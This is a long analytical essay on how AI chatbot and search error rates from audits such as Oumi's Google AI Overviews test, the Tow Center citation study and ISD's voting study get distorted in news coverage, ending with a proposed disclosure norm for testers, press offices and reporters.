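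The largest figure appeared on the site Feedbagel, in a summary of Landymore's article titled *Analysis Finds Google's AI Overviews Serve Misinformation at Massive Scale*. The summary reported the 9% error rate as "roughly five trillion incorrect answers". Landymore had correctly given five trillion as the number of searches, so the summary implied that Google answers every search wrongly, one sentence after saying that the overviews are 91% accurate. Even if every search produced an overview, a 9% error rate would mean 450 billion incorrect answers.

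### "Lies" and "nine out of ten"

Other outlets described the errors as lies. Oumi's list includes an Ars Technica headline about "millions of lies per hour" and a PCMag headline that Google's summaries are "regularly lying to you". A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, but Oumi tested only whether answers matched a key. The Times' examples look like ordinary mistakes. Google answered that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, while linking to the site that listed him. It also gave 1987 instead of 1986 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened, citing pages that gave conflicting information.

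Landymore's headline calls the scale of the misinformation "possibly unprecedented in the history of human civilization", but the article doesn't compare it with any other source. Landymore also treats the 28% error rate from Google's own tests as evidence against the overviews, but that figure is for Gemini 3 without search. If the questions were similarly difficult, the drop from 28% to 9% suggests that searching the web prevents most of the errors.

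The Decoder's headline described AI Overviews as "correct nine out of ten times". That is the same result as one wrong answer in ten, but someone who reads only the headline will probably be reassured. The article itself was among the most careful, explaining that SimpleQA's questions were deliberately tricky and meant for models without internet access, and that the AI grader could make mistakes.

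Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* (2026) doubted that 91% accuracy was very inaccurate, though it mistakenly described the 4,326 searches as overviews. Search Engine Land reported both the accuracy rate and the errors in its headline, "90% accurate, yet millions of errors remain".

The favorable framing also led to a mistake. Popular Science, in *Study: Google's AI Overviews show millions of wrong answers every hour*, reported that the overviews were "correct and reputably sourced" nine times out of ten. Oumi found that 91% were correct, but only 39% were also fully supported by their sources. Readers of that sentence would not learn that sourcing was the weaker result and had got worse since October.

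The Decoder also asked whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary search results, which contain errors too. Oumi could have tested this by grading the top ordinary result for each question against the same answer key.

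## What happens to a figure as it is repeated and read

In July 2026 a WIRED article stated that more than 60% of AI search responses were inaccurate. The claim spread on social media, and one news aggregator presented it as the result of WIRED's own investigation. The figure almost certainly comes from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, which tested eight AI search tools in February 2025 and published the results the next month. People who saw the claim in July 2026 were therefore reading a 17-month-old result, but they could not tell its age from the sentence.

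### The test behind the 60%

The Tow Center's researchers randomly picked ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and chose an excerpt from each article. According to Columbia Journalism Review, they gave every excerpt to ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek Search, Copilot, Grok-2, Grok-3 and Gemini, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, publication date and web address. They ran each query once, for a total of 1,600.

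The researchers then checked by hand whether each tool had found the right article, publisher and link. They labelled responses as correct, correct but incomplete, partially incorrect or completely incorrect. Two further labels covered responses that gave no information and cases where the publisher blocked the tool's crawler, the program that collects web pages for it.

Together, the eight tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok-3 on 94%, and leaving out Grok-3 would lower the average by almost 5 points. Some of Grok-3's problems were with links, as 154 of its 200 citations led to error pages, sometimes after it had identified the article correctly. Copilot declined more questions than it answered, which lowered the combined rate because refusals counted as queries but not as incorrect answers.

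The test is good evidence that these tools gave wrong answers with too much confidence. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, signaled doubt only 15 times and never declined to answer. But the task was narrow, and the researchers warned that it might not reflect typical use and cautioned against extending the findings to all models. The claim that spread in 2026 omitted nearly all the information a reader would need to interpret it.

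| Missing detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The tools had to identify the source of a news excerpt | People ask AI search tools many other kinds of question |
| The researchers chose excerpts that Google could trace | Ordinary search had an advantage by design |
| The tests took place in February 2025 | The tools have changed since, and xAI's default model was Grok 4.3 by June 2026 |
| Error rates ranged from 37% to 94% | The choice of tool made a large difference |
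| Some publishers blocked some of the tools | Declining was then often the best response |
| The researchers ran each query once | Another run would probably produce different answers |
| The Tow Center did the work | Readers who look for a WIRED investigation won't find the method |

Journalists began shortening the result soon after it came out. Fortune (2025) kept the qualifier "when citing news" in reporting that the tools were wrong over 60% of the time. TechSpot wrote that AI search engines "are inaccurate 60 percent of the time", although it also described the task. Government Technology's *How often do AI search engines cite incorrect sources?* turned the result into a quiz question with the answer "Sixty percent of the time", and put the method underneath. A reader of that quiz could easily think that 60% of the links under ordinary AI answers are wrong, which the Tow Center didn't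 measure.

None of these articles hid the method, but a short sentence in the present tense is easy to copy, and people who copy it leave out the method.

### Who adds the exaggeration

The best evidence on where exaggeration starts comes from health news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, the journal articles behind them, and 668 news stories. It looked for three kinds of statement that went further than the journal article: advice to readers, a claim of cause where the data showed only a correlation, and a conclusion about people from research on animals or cells.

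| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories after an exaggerated release | Share of news stories after any other release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claim of cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusion about people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Applying these rates to the number of stories in each group suggests that about three-quarters of the stories with exaggerated advice followed a release that already contained it. Journalists probably added most of the rest.

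The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news. Some findings may tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. The study also measured exaggeration against the journal articles, which can be exaggerated themselves.

Exaggeration brought the universities little or no extra news coverage. Of the press releases with exaggerated advice, 59% led to at least one news story, compared with 52% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The differences for the other two kinds of exaggeration were equally small.

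Several of the same researchers later ran an experiment, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases before publication, and they randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested a headline and main claim that matched the strength of the evidence. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and the fourth got only a synonym for an unimportant word.

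The releases led to 2,257 news items. 56% of news headlines matched the evidence where the researchers had set out to correct the claims, compared with 52% elsewhere. For the main claims in the stories, the figures were 62% and 60%, a difference that could be due to chance.

These effects are small, but the trial was a weak test. Many releases were already accurate, and the press offices could refuse any suggestion. Of the 144 releases in the two groups assigned to receive corrected claims, only 35 went out with a new main claim and only 9 with a new headline. When Adams and colleagues sorted the releases by the accuracy of their final text, 60% of news headlines matched the evidence after an accurate release and 32% after an inaccurate one. That gap is much larger, but this comparison was not randomized, so other differences between the releases may explain part of it.

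More cautious press releases did not seem to get less news coverage. In the randomized comparison, 55% of releases made the news whether or not the researchers had tried to correct their claims. Press offices may also have become more careful on their own, since *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports an improvement after the earlier research.

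Nobody seems to have made a similar count for AI error rates. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reviews research on AI in the news, but that research is mostly about other questions, such as whether the coverage is positive and which experts journalists quote. The cases in the earlier sections suggest that both the sources of the figures and journalists contribute. The EBU itself changed "issue" to "error", while a journalist changed Product.ai's "conflicts" to wrong answers, and The New York Times multiplied Google's error rate by its search volume.

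### A share of what?

A reader who gets an accurate percentage still has to work out what it is a percentage of. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) studied this problem with weather forecasts in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*. They asked 750 people in public places in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. The options were rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow.

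When meteorologists forecast a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, they mean that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. In a survey that offered three meanings, about two-thirds of New Yorkers chose this one, but only between a fifth and a third of people did in each European city. The most common choice there was that it will rain 30% of the time tomorrow. Many Europeans picked the correct meaning as the least sensible of the three, and one person in Milan called it "most absurd".

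Familiarity with such forecasts helped only a little. Dutch media had published rain probabilities since 1975 and the Greek mass media didn't publish them at all, but most people in both Amsterdam and Athens chose a wrong meaning. Americans misread these forecasts too. The psychologist Susan Joslyn told the University of Washington (2009) that many people think a 20% chance of rain means it will rain over 20% of the area or for 20% of the time.

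Gigerenzer and colleagues blame forecasters for leaving out the reference class, the set of events that the percentage counts. They give the example of a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

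"Chatbots are wrong 57% of the time" leaves out the same information. It could mean that 57% of answers contain a fault or that 57% of the statements in a typical answer are false. A reader who assumes the second meaning will expect most of what a chatbot writes about money to be false, although Saturn could fail an answer for omitting a single deadline.

Misreading a percentage doesn't always change what people do. Gigerenzer and colleagues also asked at what chance of rain people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 56% among those who chose the correct meaning, 54% among those who thought the percentage referred to time and 51% among those who thought it referred to region. People may have learned from experience when an umbrella is worth carrying, whatever they think the number means. Chatbot users get less of this kind of experience because they often never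 find out that an answer was wrong.

People interpret percentages about chatbots in different ways too. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American AI users aged 16 to 29 about designs that showed a chatbot's confidence in its answer, for example as "85%". Some took the percentage as the probability that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source, and several switched between meanings during the interview. Most still preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence" because it seemed more exact.

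Eight interviews are too few to show how common each meaning is, and a confidence score for one answer is different from a published error rate. But the interviewees had the same confusion as the people in the rain survey, and a newspaper headline usually includes even less explanation than the designs they saw.

### Whether a stated accuracy changes behavior

Warren and colleagues also ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some versions carried a confidence label or percentage, some listed sources, and some had neither. These indicators slightly affected how people judged the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once the researchers told them whether the answer was correct.

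Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of stated accuracy more directly in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*. They had 94 people, recruited mostly from German universities, decide whether two photographs showed the same man. Each person judged 192 pairs and saw an AI's verdict for three-quarters of them. The researchers described the AI as 95% accurate for some of these pairs, 70% accurate for others, and of unknown accuracy for the rest. They explained that the number meant the share of correct decisions overall. In fact, the AI was the same throughout and was right about 93% of the time.

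People did about equally well in all three conditions, and chance could explain the differences. If anything, they did slightly better without an accuracy figure. A 25-point difference in stated accuracy therefore had little or no effect on their results. However, the AI was wrong on only 14 pairs, too few to establish whether people who believed it was 95% accurate followed its mistakes more readily.

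Other studies, cited in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), found that information about a system's accuracy made people rely on it more. According to the research review in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022), telling people that a system is accurate can increase their reliance on it up to a point, but less than seeing it give correct answers does.

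People seem to rely more on their own experience with an AI than on a stated error rate. This makes sense when they can recognize its mistakes, as they sometimes can when comparing two faces. But people asking about pension tax usually can't tell when the AI is wrong, and a series of fluent answers may reassure them more than a headline error rate worries them. Published error rates are probably most useful for such questions, but none of these experiments tested how people respond to a rate they read in the news.

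### Compared with what?

The AI in the face-matching experiment was wrong about 7% of the time. Kokje and colleagues note that people commonly get 10–20% of such comparisons wrong under ideal conditions, even when matching faces is their job. The comparison is rough because the photographs differ between studies, but without the human figure a reader could not judge whether 7% is too high for checking passports.

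Few of the audits behind the headlines include such a baseline, but a test of false claims published by NPR and NewsGuard in August 2026 does. The researchers took 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025, such as the claim that Ukraine had bombed one of its own historic monasteries. They wrote a neutral and a leading question about each, and put all 30 to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, for a total of 180 responses. They also entered the questions into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex.

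NPR checked whether each response began with an accurate answer or challenged the false premise, whether it accurately analyzed the claim or its sources at any point, and whether it reached the correct conclusion. A response that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, one that met none counted as a complete failure, and any other response counted as "muddled". The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

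Chatbots debunked foreign propaganda more often than ordinary search results did, which makes their performance look fairly good. A headline could have reported the same performance as chatbots failing to debunk a quarter of the propaganda. Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington, Bothell, told NPR that an educator would be "ecstatic" if three-quarters of students got such an assignment right using a search engine.

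The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. They debunked most of the narratives, but left them unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. A single rate for "AI" would have hidden that one kind of product did better than search and another did worse.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Chatbots and search engines were scored by different rules, because a list of links doesn't give an answer. A search page failed only if all the relevant links repeated the falsehood, so it passed if it had one good link at the bottom, even though many people would never click on it. The rule for chatbots was also generous, because only complete failures counted. Meta AI presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France as a magazine's reporting and added a caution in the sixth paragraph. An answer like that is misleading, but a single accurate caution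 can move it from complete failure to muddled.

For the same reason, the quarter of responses that were not debunks is not comparable with the failure rate for search. The quarter includes muddled answers, and the search figure has no equivalent category.

Including Yandex, which few Americans use, may also have made search look worse, since some of the narratives were Russian. Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half, so their summaries were tested on different sets of questions. With only 15 narratives, a different selection could have changed the results considerably. But every product was given the same questions, which makes the comparison between chatbots and search more reliable than either rate alone.

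Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses offered useful context and links. The first point limits how well the rates reflect everyday use, but it applies equally to the chatbots and the search results. The findings were also partly out of date when they were published, because Bing no longer produced AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR had shared with Microsoft.

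In the Tow Center's test, by contrast, AI tools did far worse than Google. But the researchers had picked only excerpts for which Google returned the source among its first three results, so Google could not fail by that standard. This was a sensible way to test whether AI tools could do a job that search already did well, but it doesn't show which is better at tracing excerpts in general. A fair test of that would choose the excerpts without looking at Google's results first.

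### Questions to ask about a reported figure

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit research group, is useful for practice because it describes its method in detail. The researchers collected 2,400 responses from six chatbots about voting in ten US states. Their first finding is that 29% of responses to ordinary English questions were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated.

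ISD measured the figure in June 2026 and published it in September, the month OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The test used an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5. ISD also recommends that policymakers encourage independent evaluation of AI models. It does this work itself, which gives it an interest in the subject, though a milder one than a company selling a rival product would have.

An error rate also depends on what counted as wrong. In ISD's study, 6% of responses were inaccurate, 6% were outdated (for example, giving an old deadline for correcting a signature in Arizona) and 16% were incomplete or unclear. These don't add up to 29% because of rounding. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that 12% of responses could meaningfully mislead voters and affect their ability to vote. That may be too low by their own rubric, which defined an incomplete response as one that could lead to a rejected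 ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away. In practice, some responses in that category omitted only details that were "arguably" useful. The share of responses that could cause someone to lose their vote is therefore somewhere between 12% and 29%.

A reader also needs to know what total the percentage is a share of. The 29% covers only the 900 responses to ordinary questions in English (15 questions in ten states for six chatbots). The full set of 2,400 also includes Spanish responses and answers to leading questions about disputed claims. Applying the 29% to all 2,400 in a headline would give about 700 faulty answers instead of about 260. Refusals hardly affect the percentage, since the published categories already add up to roughly 100%.

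An error rate also depends on which questions are asked. ISD asked current and former election officials whether its prompts reflected what voters want to know, which is better than relying on its own judgment. But it chose the ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and de la Fuente and colleagues warn against treating the results as typical of the country. The wording also made a difference. When ISD asked directly about the identification digits on Utah's mail ballots, 10 of 12 responses explained that a ballot without them can still count if the signature matches. When it asked three broader questions about voting by mail, only 4 of 36 responses explained this.

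Readers can then look for the result for the product they use. GPT-5.5 fell short in 11% of its English responses and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16%. The other four fell short in 34% to 39%, so the average of 29% doesn't describe any of the six. ISD tested the default free models with web search on, but reached five of them through an API instead of the apps that voters use. It had to question Meta's chatbot by hand, and says that chatbot's results are not directly comparable with the rest.

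The precision of each result also depends on how many questions it rests on. Each chatbot answered 150 ordinary English questions, one time per question. That gives the weaker four a margin of error of about ±8 points, so the study can't rank them, but their gap to GPT-5.5 is far too large to be chance.

A figure that describes a change or a difference is easy to misread without both of the rates behind it. ISD's summary says that accuracy "declined 16 percent" in Spanish. Accuracy was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish, a drop of 16 percentage points, or 23% of the English rate. The summary also calls Spanish responses "6 percent more likely" to be outdated or inaccurate. The share of such responses was 12% in English and 18% in Spanish, so they were 50% more likely in Spanish. A journalist who copied the summary's phrase would greatly understate the gap for Spanish speakers.

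Finally, readers need to know how often people would go wrong without the chatbot. ISD didn't test search engines or voters working on their own, so its study can't show whether chatbots leave voters better or worse informed. A voter who checked the official state website might well do better, since ISD took most of its correct answers from such sites. But de la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to check those sites for outdated pages and PDFs, which could mislead a voter as easily as a chatbot could.

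## Rules for reporting error rates to the public

Opinion pollsters had a similar problem long before chatbots. A headline that 43% of people support a policy leaves out how the pollster worded the question, whom the poll reached and how many people said they didn't know. Pollsters responded with disclosure codes, which require them to publish their methods but let them choose which methods to use. Medical researchers have since written checklists for studies of chatbots, and two American authorities have acted against companies over accuracy claims. These rules rarely apply to audits by broadcasters, charities or startups, but together they contain most of what a rule for such audits would need.

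### Disclosure codes for opinion polls

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) opened its Transparency Initiative to survey organizations in October 2014. Members must publish certain details with their results, including the sponsor, the exact wording of the questions, the dates, how they chose the sample, the number of responses and, for random samples, the margin of error. They must also discuss whether the margin allows for clustering, which arises in AI tests when many questions are about the same passage. Members should provide further details within 30 days to anyone who asks.

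The list also covers content analysis, in which researchers sort material such as news articles into categories, much like a chatbot audit. AAPOR requires members to report how many people did the sorting, whether their agreement was measured, and the result. Under that rule, the EBU would have had to disclose whether it had measured agreement among its 271 journalists. The share of responses with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, and some of that variation could come from journalists applying different standards.

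Joining AAPOR's Transparency Initiative is voluntary and free. Two reviewers check two of the applicant's reports, and the association checks two more every two years. Members don't always comply fully. AAPOR's *Transparency Initiative Update* mentions incomplete descriptions of the people a sample can't reach, such as residents of new buildings missing from a list of addresses. For AI, the equivalent of those people would be the 63% of questions that Oumi left out of its analysis of Google's AI Overviews.

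The British Polling Council's *Overview Of The Rules Of Disclosure* requires members to name the client, the dates, the population and the sample size, and to make full tables available within two working days. Two of its other rules would also suit AI audits. A firm that polls voting intentions must disclose any change in its method since its last such poll, including how it treats "don't know" answers and refusals. NewsGuard made this kind of change in 2025, when its headline rate counted only false answers, after combining false answers and refusals in 2024. If a client publishes part of a private poll, the pollster must also release any unpublished findings that cast doubt on the published part. A similar rule would stop AI companies from quoting their best test result while withholding a worse one.

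The council also requires election polls to carry a standard statement that, based on past elections, there is a 9 in 10 chance that a party's true support is within 4 points of the poll's estimate. At the same level of confidence, the usual margin-of-error formula gives only ±2.5 points for a party on 35% in a poll of 1,000 people. The council's margin is wider because past errors also reflect unrepresentative samples and other faults that the formula ignores.

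Chatbot testers rarely learn the true error rate, but they can repeat an audit and measure how much the results vary. Across the six NewsGuard audits from July 2024 to August 2025 whose counts appear above, the share of false answers had a standard deviation of about 7 points. For 300 responses with 25% false, the formula gives a standard error of only 2.5 points. Some of the variation may reflect real changes in the chatbots. But with a standard deviation of 7 points, two audits would typically differ by about 10 points, so the rise from 18% to 35% is less remarkable than it looks.

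Both codes have limits. Neither body judges whether a method is good, and the British Polling Council's *Making A Complaint* explains that members may not use their membership as a mark of quality. The codes bind pollsters but not newspapers, and British pollsters only have to "endeavour" to get the media to include the required details. In *rules and practices of political opinion polls*, John Curtice found that the division of work between pollster and client was unclear in two cases before the 2015 election.

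Rules can also lag behind methods. According to British Polling Council minutes, most press enquiries to the council's president during one election were about MRP, a statistical model that estimates results in each constituency, but the rules had relatively little on it. In 2018 a House of Lords committee wanted the council to take on more oversight and make pollsters disclose all sources of funding, according to the UK Parliament's *time for better oversight of polling and online political communications*. The council's current list requires the client's name but doesn't mention other funders, whereas the American list requires both.

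In the United States, the requirement to disclose came from journals instead. Amstat News' *AAPOR’s Polling Transparency Initiative Officially Launches* reports that the association's three journals began to require every item on the list from authors who submit manuscripts. Pollsters who don't publish in those journals can still choose not to follow the code.

### Checklists for medical chatbots and AI evaluations

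Research on medical chatbots badly needed such a code. The CHART Collaborative's *Reporting Guideline for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025) began with a review of 137 studies published within a year of ChatGPT's release. Fewer than 40% reported key details such as the test date or the number of chat sessions or prompts. Most didn't give enough information to identify the model, so nobody could repeat the test or tell whether the result was out of date.

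The collaborative surveyed 531 researchers, doctors, editors, patients and others, and a panel of 48 agreed on the final checklist of 12 items with 39 subitems. The checklist covers the model and its version, the source of the prompts, the date and place of each query, the grading, the sample size and the funding. An accompanying diagram has spaces for the number of missing or invalid responses, the number of repeated queries, and any discrepancies between them. Six journals published the guideline at the same time, according to the EQUATOR Network, which promotes good reporting in health research.

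*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of medical studies. It has 19 main items and 50 subitems, and 14 of the main items and 32 of the subitems apply to every study. Both checklists affect authors mainly when a journal, editor or reviewer asks for them.

There is little evidence on whether these checklists have improved practice. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to published studies of kidney medicine and found that most described their aims adequately, but many left out details of their data and prompts, and few shared code. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (2026) found that reporting was also inadequate in radiology. These reviews show that reporting was poor, but they don't show whether a checklist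 improves it, since many of the studies presumably came out before the checklists did. A fair test would compare similar studies from journals that enforce a checklist and journals that don't.

Some recent studies follow these rules. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing inflammatory bowel disease questions* followed CHART and reported refusals separately (0 of 100 responses). This takes one line and lets readers compare the study's error rates with others without wondering about refusals. *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots*, which tested five chatbots on 61 questions about bacterial vaginosis, warns in its conclusion that the results do not establish stable rankings or safety in real use.

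Outside medicine, guidance on AI evaluations mostly covers statistics, such as the advice from NIST, Miller and Fiedler on margins of error and AI graders. Laboratories don't have to follow it, and publishers often don't report even their prompts or settings. It is also written for researchers, so it is little help to a press officer who has to explain an error rate in two sentences.

### Two cases about sellers' accuracy claims

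The law is stricter with companies that advertise a product's accuracy. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which had advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado took that figure from tests on academic writing, although its customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday text.

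Students in Norway, not Workado, had developed the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis. They trained it on research abstracts by people and ChatGPT, and posted their test results online. Workado's 98.3% was a real test result, but only for academic text. On a mixture of human and AI-written text from outside academia, the model's best accuracy was 74.5%. It recognized only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

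Workado's claim was far from the truth, but the FTC then made a similar mistake. Its April 2025 announcement gave the tool's "accuracy rate on general-purpose content" as 53%, and an official described the tool as no better than a coin toss. But 53.2% is the share of AI-written texts that the tool detected, while accuracy is the share of all texts, human and AI-written, that it classified correctly. If the 53.2% and 74.5% figures come from the same test and half of its texts were human, the tool must have recognized about 96% of the human texts, because (53.2 + 95.8)/2 = 74.5. A coin toss would misclassify half of them.

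The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, settled the case without an admission of wrongdoing. For 20 years, Workado may make claims about how well its detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and it has reliable evidence for them. It must keep the test data, its reasons for thinking the data suit customers' expected use, and its statistical analyses. It must also email its subscribers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The order imposes no fine, but each violation could cost Workado up to $53,088.

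The public gets little of this evidence. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado would have had to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order doesn't include this requirement, although one sentence still refers to a provision on a "public statement". Two advocacy groups asked for independent testing, and one of them also asked for the tool's efficacy to be published on Workado's website. The FTC rejected both requests because it considered the ban on unsupported claims sufficient.

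The second case concerned Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI summarizes patients' records for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In a press release about its settlement with the company, the Texas Attorney General (2024) called the company's figures "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived hospitals.

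It is unclear from the rate as quoted what the 100,000 are, or what makes a hallucination severe. If they are summaries, someone would have to check about 300,000 of them and find no severe hallucination to be 95% confident in the claim. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. That was enough for such a check in principle, but a person would have had to compare each summary with the patient's record.

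Pieces denied any wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed to disclose more clearly how it describes its products' performance, and to tell customers how to use the products and how they could cause harm. The company then complained that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement. The release describes the allegations at length but leaves out the company's denial, so a hospital manager who read only the release would have thought the case was stronger than it appears in the agreement.

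These cases don't apply to most of the error rates in the news. Both concerned what a company told customers about its own product, and the FTC's order covers only advertising and sales. A newspaper that reports a broadcaster's audit is not advertising anything, and American law strongly protects such reporting. Saturn and Product.ai are closer to being covered because they sell products that compete with or build on chatbots. If one of them used its study in an advertisement, a regulator might ask for evidence. But the 57% and the 86% may well be correct counts under unusual definitions, and often somebody else chose the misleading word. Most of the problem is therefore left to voluntary rules.

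### A minimum norm

A norm for public error rates could have nine items, each based on a mistake that somebody has made or could easily make.

| What to publish | The mistake it addresses |
|---|---|
| What the tester asked, and how it chose the questions | The Decoder reported OpenAI's SimpleQA scores, then had to add that the questions were particularly difficult |
| The product, its version and the date | In July 2026 people shared the Tow Center's result from February 2025 as if it were new |
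| The number of questions and runs | Most outlets gave Oumi's sample as 4,326 searches, but the 91% rests on 1,609 overviews |
| Refusals as a separate figure | NewsGuard's false answers nearly doubled in a year, but correct debunks rose too because refusals had disappeared |
| What counted as wrong | The EBU's 45% became an "error" rate, although it included correct answers without a link |
| The unit counted | Product.ai's share of questions with a conflict became the share of the time that chatbots are wrong |
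| The margin of error | Gemini's false answers rose from 7% to 17% in NewsGuard's audits, which was a change from two answers to five |
| A baseline, or a statement that there is none | Landymore called the scale of Google's misinformation possibly unprecedented without comparing it with any other source |
| Who paid for the test, and what they sell | Searchable led with the 64% of shops that chatbots got something wrong about, and it sells help with that problem |

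In many of these cases the tester had already published the missing detail. The EBU had a table for each kind of issue, and the Tow Center described its method next to its results. A rule that only required disclosure somewhere would have prevented few of the mistakes. Four of the nine items should appear in the same sentence as the percentage or in the next one: what the tester asked, what counted as wrong, the unit, and who ran the test if they have something to sell. Without the first three, a reader can't tell what the percentage means, and a tester's commercial interest is a reason to check the figure more closely. The product and date should come in the opening paragraphs, because people may still be quoting the figure a year later. The rest can go further down or on a linked page.

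A report should mention refusals near the top when they are common, as they were for gpt-5-thinking-mini. A line in the method section is enough for a study like the EBU's, where the assistants declined almost no questions.

The margin of error is the hardest item to state honestly. Under the American rules, pollsters who don't use a random sample may give a measure of precision only if they explain the model behind it. Otherwise they must state that the sample was not random and that they give no such measure. Most audits also use non-random samples, since experts picked the questions, so a tester who followed the polling rule strictly would give no margin. It seems better to give the usual margin, since readers would otherwise have nothing to warn them that 40 questions are few, and to add that it covers only chance, not the choice of hard or easy questions. A tester who calculated the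 margin from repeated runs of the same questions should say so.

Measuring a baseline can be expensive, so the rule also lets researchers state that they did not measure one. A sentence such as "We did not test search engines or people on the same questions" is easy to add, and it should discourage reporters from writing that chatbots make people worse informed.

### Who should do what

Responsibility for these items should go to whoever can most easily supply or lose them.

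The tester has to publish the counts as well as the percentages, along with the rubric and enough marked examples for others to judge how strict the marking was. Outsiders can use the counts to correct a bad summary. Because the EBU published results for each assistant, anyone can work out that its overall figure of 45% would have been 34% without Gemini. Testers should also keep their records and answer questions about them, as pollsters do.

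The press office should describe what was counted in the tester's own words. If the tester counted "issues", the release shouldn't call them "errors" or "misrepresentation". This may be the most useful duty, because Sumner and colleagues' research on health news suggests that exaggerated stories often start with exaggerated releases, and a release is easier to fix than dozens of articles.

Reporters should name the tester, its commercial interest, the product and the date, and ask for anything the release leaves out. They should check that the percentages add up, which would have exposed the mistakes in the DeepLearning.AI and VOA articles. A reporter who multiplies an error rate by the number of times people use a product should state every assumption, as Chandler did for the share of Google searches that show an overview.

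Headline writers have the least space and often haven't read the study, so they need a simple rule, which is to keep the reporter's noun and verb. If the article's first sentence says "incorrect or incomplete", the headline shouldn't say "wrong".

Nobody can enforce this division at present. Chatbot testers have no equivalent of the British Polling Council, and they could not easily form one because they range from a broadcasters' union to a coupon company. Newsrooms are better placed to act, since an editor could refuse to publish an error rate without the first six items, much as the pollsters' journals refuse manuscripts. Testers who want coverage would then have a reason to supply them. A single news agency with such a rule might have more effect than a code signed by fifty testers, because many outlets reprint agency stories.

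### Two headlines rewritten

Professional Adviser's headline on the Saturn study was "AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time". A version that follows the norm could be:

> Saturn, which sells AI software to financial advisers, tested 17 AI models on 121 money questions. It found that 57% of answers got something wrong or left out something Saturn required. Omissions caused more than half of the failures.

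Tech.co's headline on the Product.ai study was "Study: AI Shopping Assistants Are Wrong 86% of the Time". It could become:

> Four AI chatbots gave conflicting details on 86% of 220 shopping questions, according to Product.ai, which runs a rival shopping assistant. Researchers found that 85% of the prices they could check were right.

Both versions keep the original percentage, and neither makes the chatbots look good, since a shopper should still worry about a price that is wrong 15% of the time. But the first would no longer lead readers to think that most of what a chatbot says about money is false, and the second would give them a figure that applies to a single answer. The article would still have to report refusals, the number of runs and any baseline.

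### Objections to the norm

The full statements above are too long for a headline, which has room for about ten words, but an accurate word usually takes up no more space than a misleading one. "AI chatbots disagree on 86% of shopping questions, rival firm finds" has 11 words, one more than Tech.co's headline. Replacing "inaccurate" with "wrong or incomplete" adds two words to Professional Adviser's. AIBuilder Marketplace fitted the count, the denominator and a careful description of the fault into "8 of 17 AI answers quoted a price we could not find". A more serious problem is that accurate headlines may attract fewer readers. The experiment on press releases suggests that cautious wording loses little coverage, but it measured whether journalists ran a story, not how many people clicked on it.

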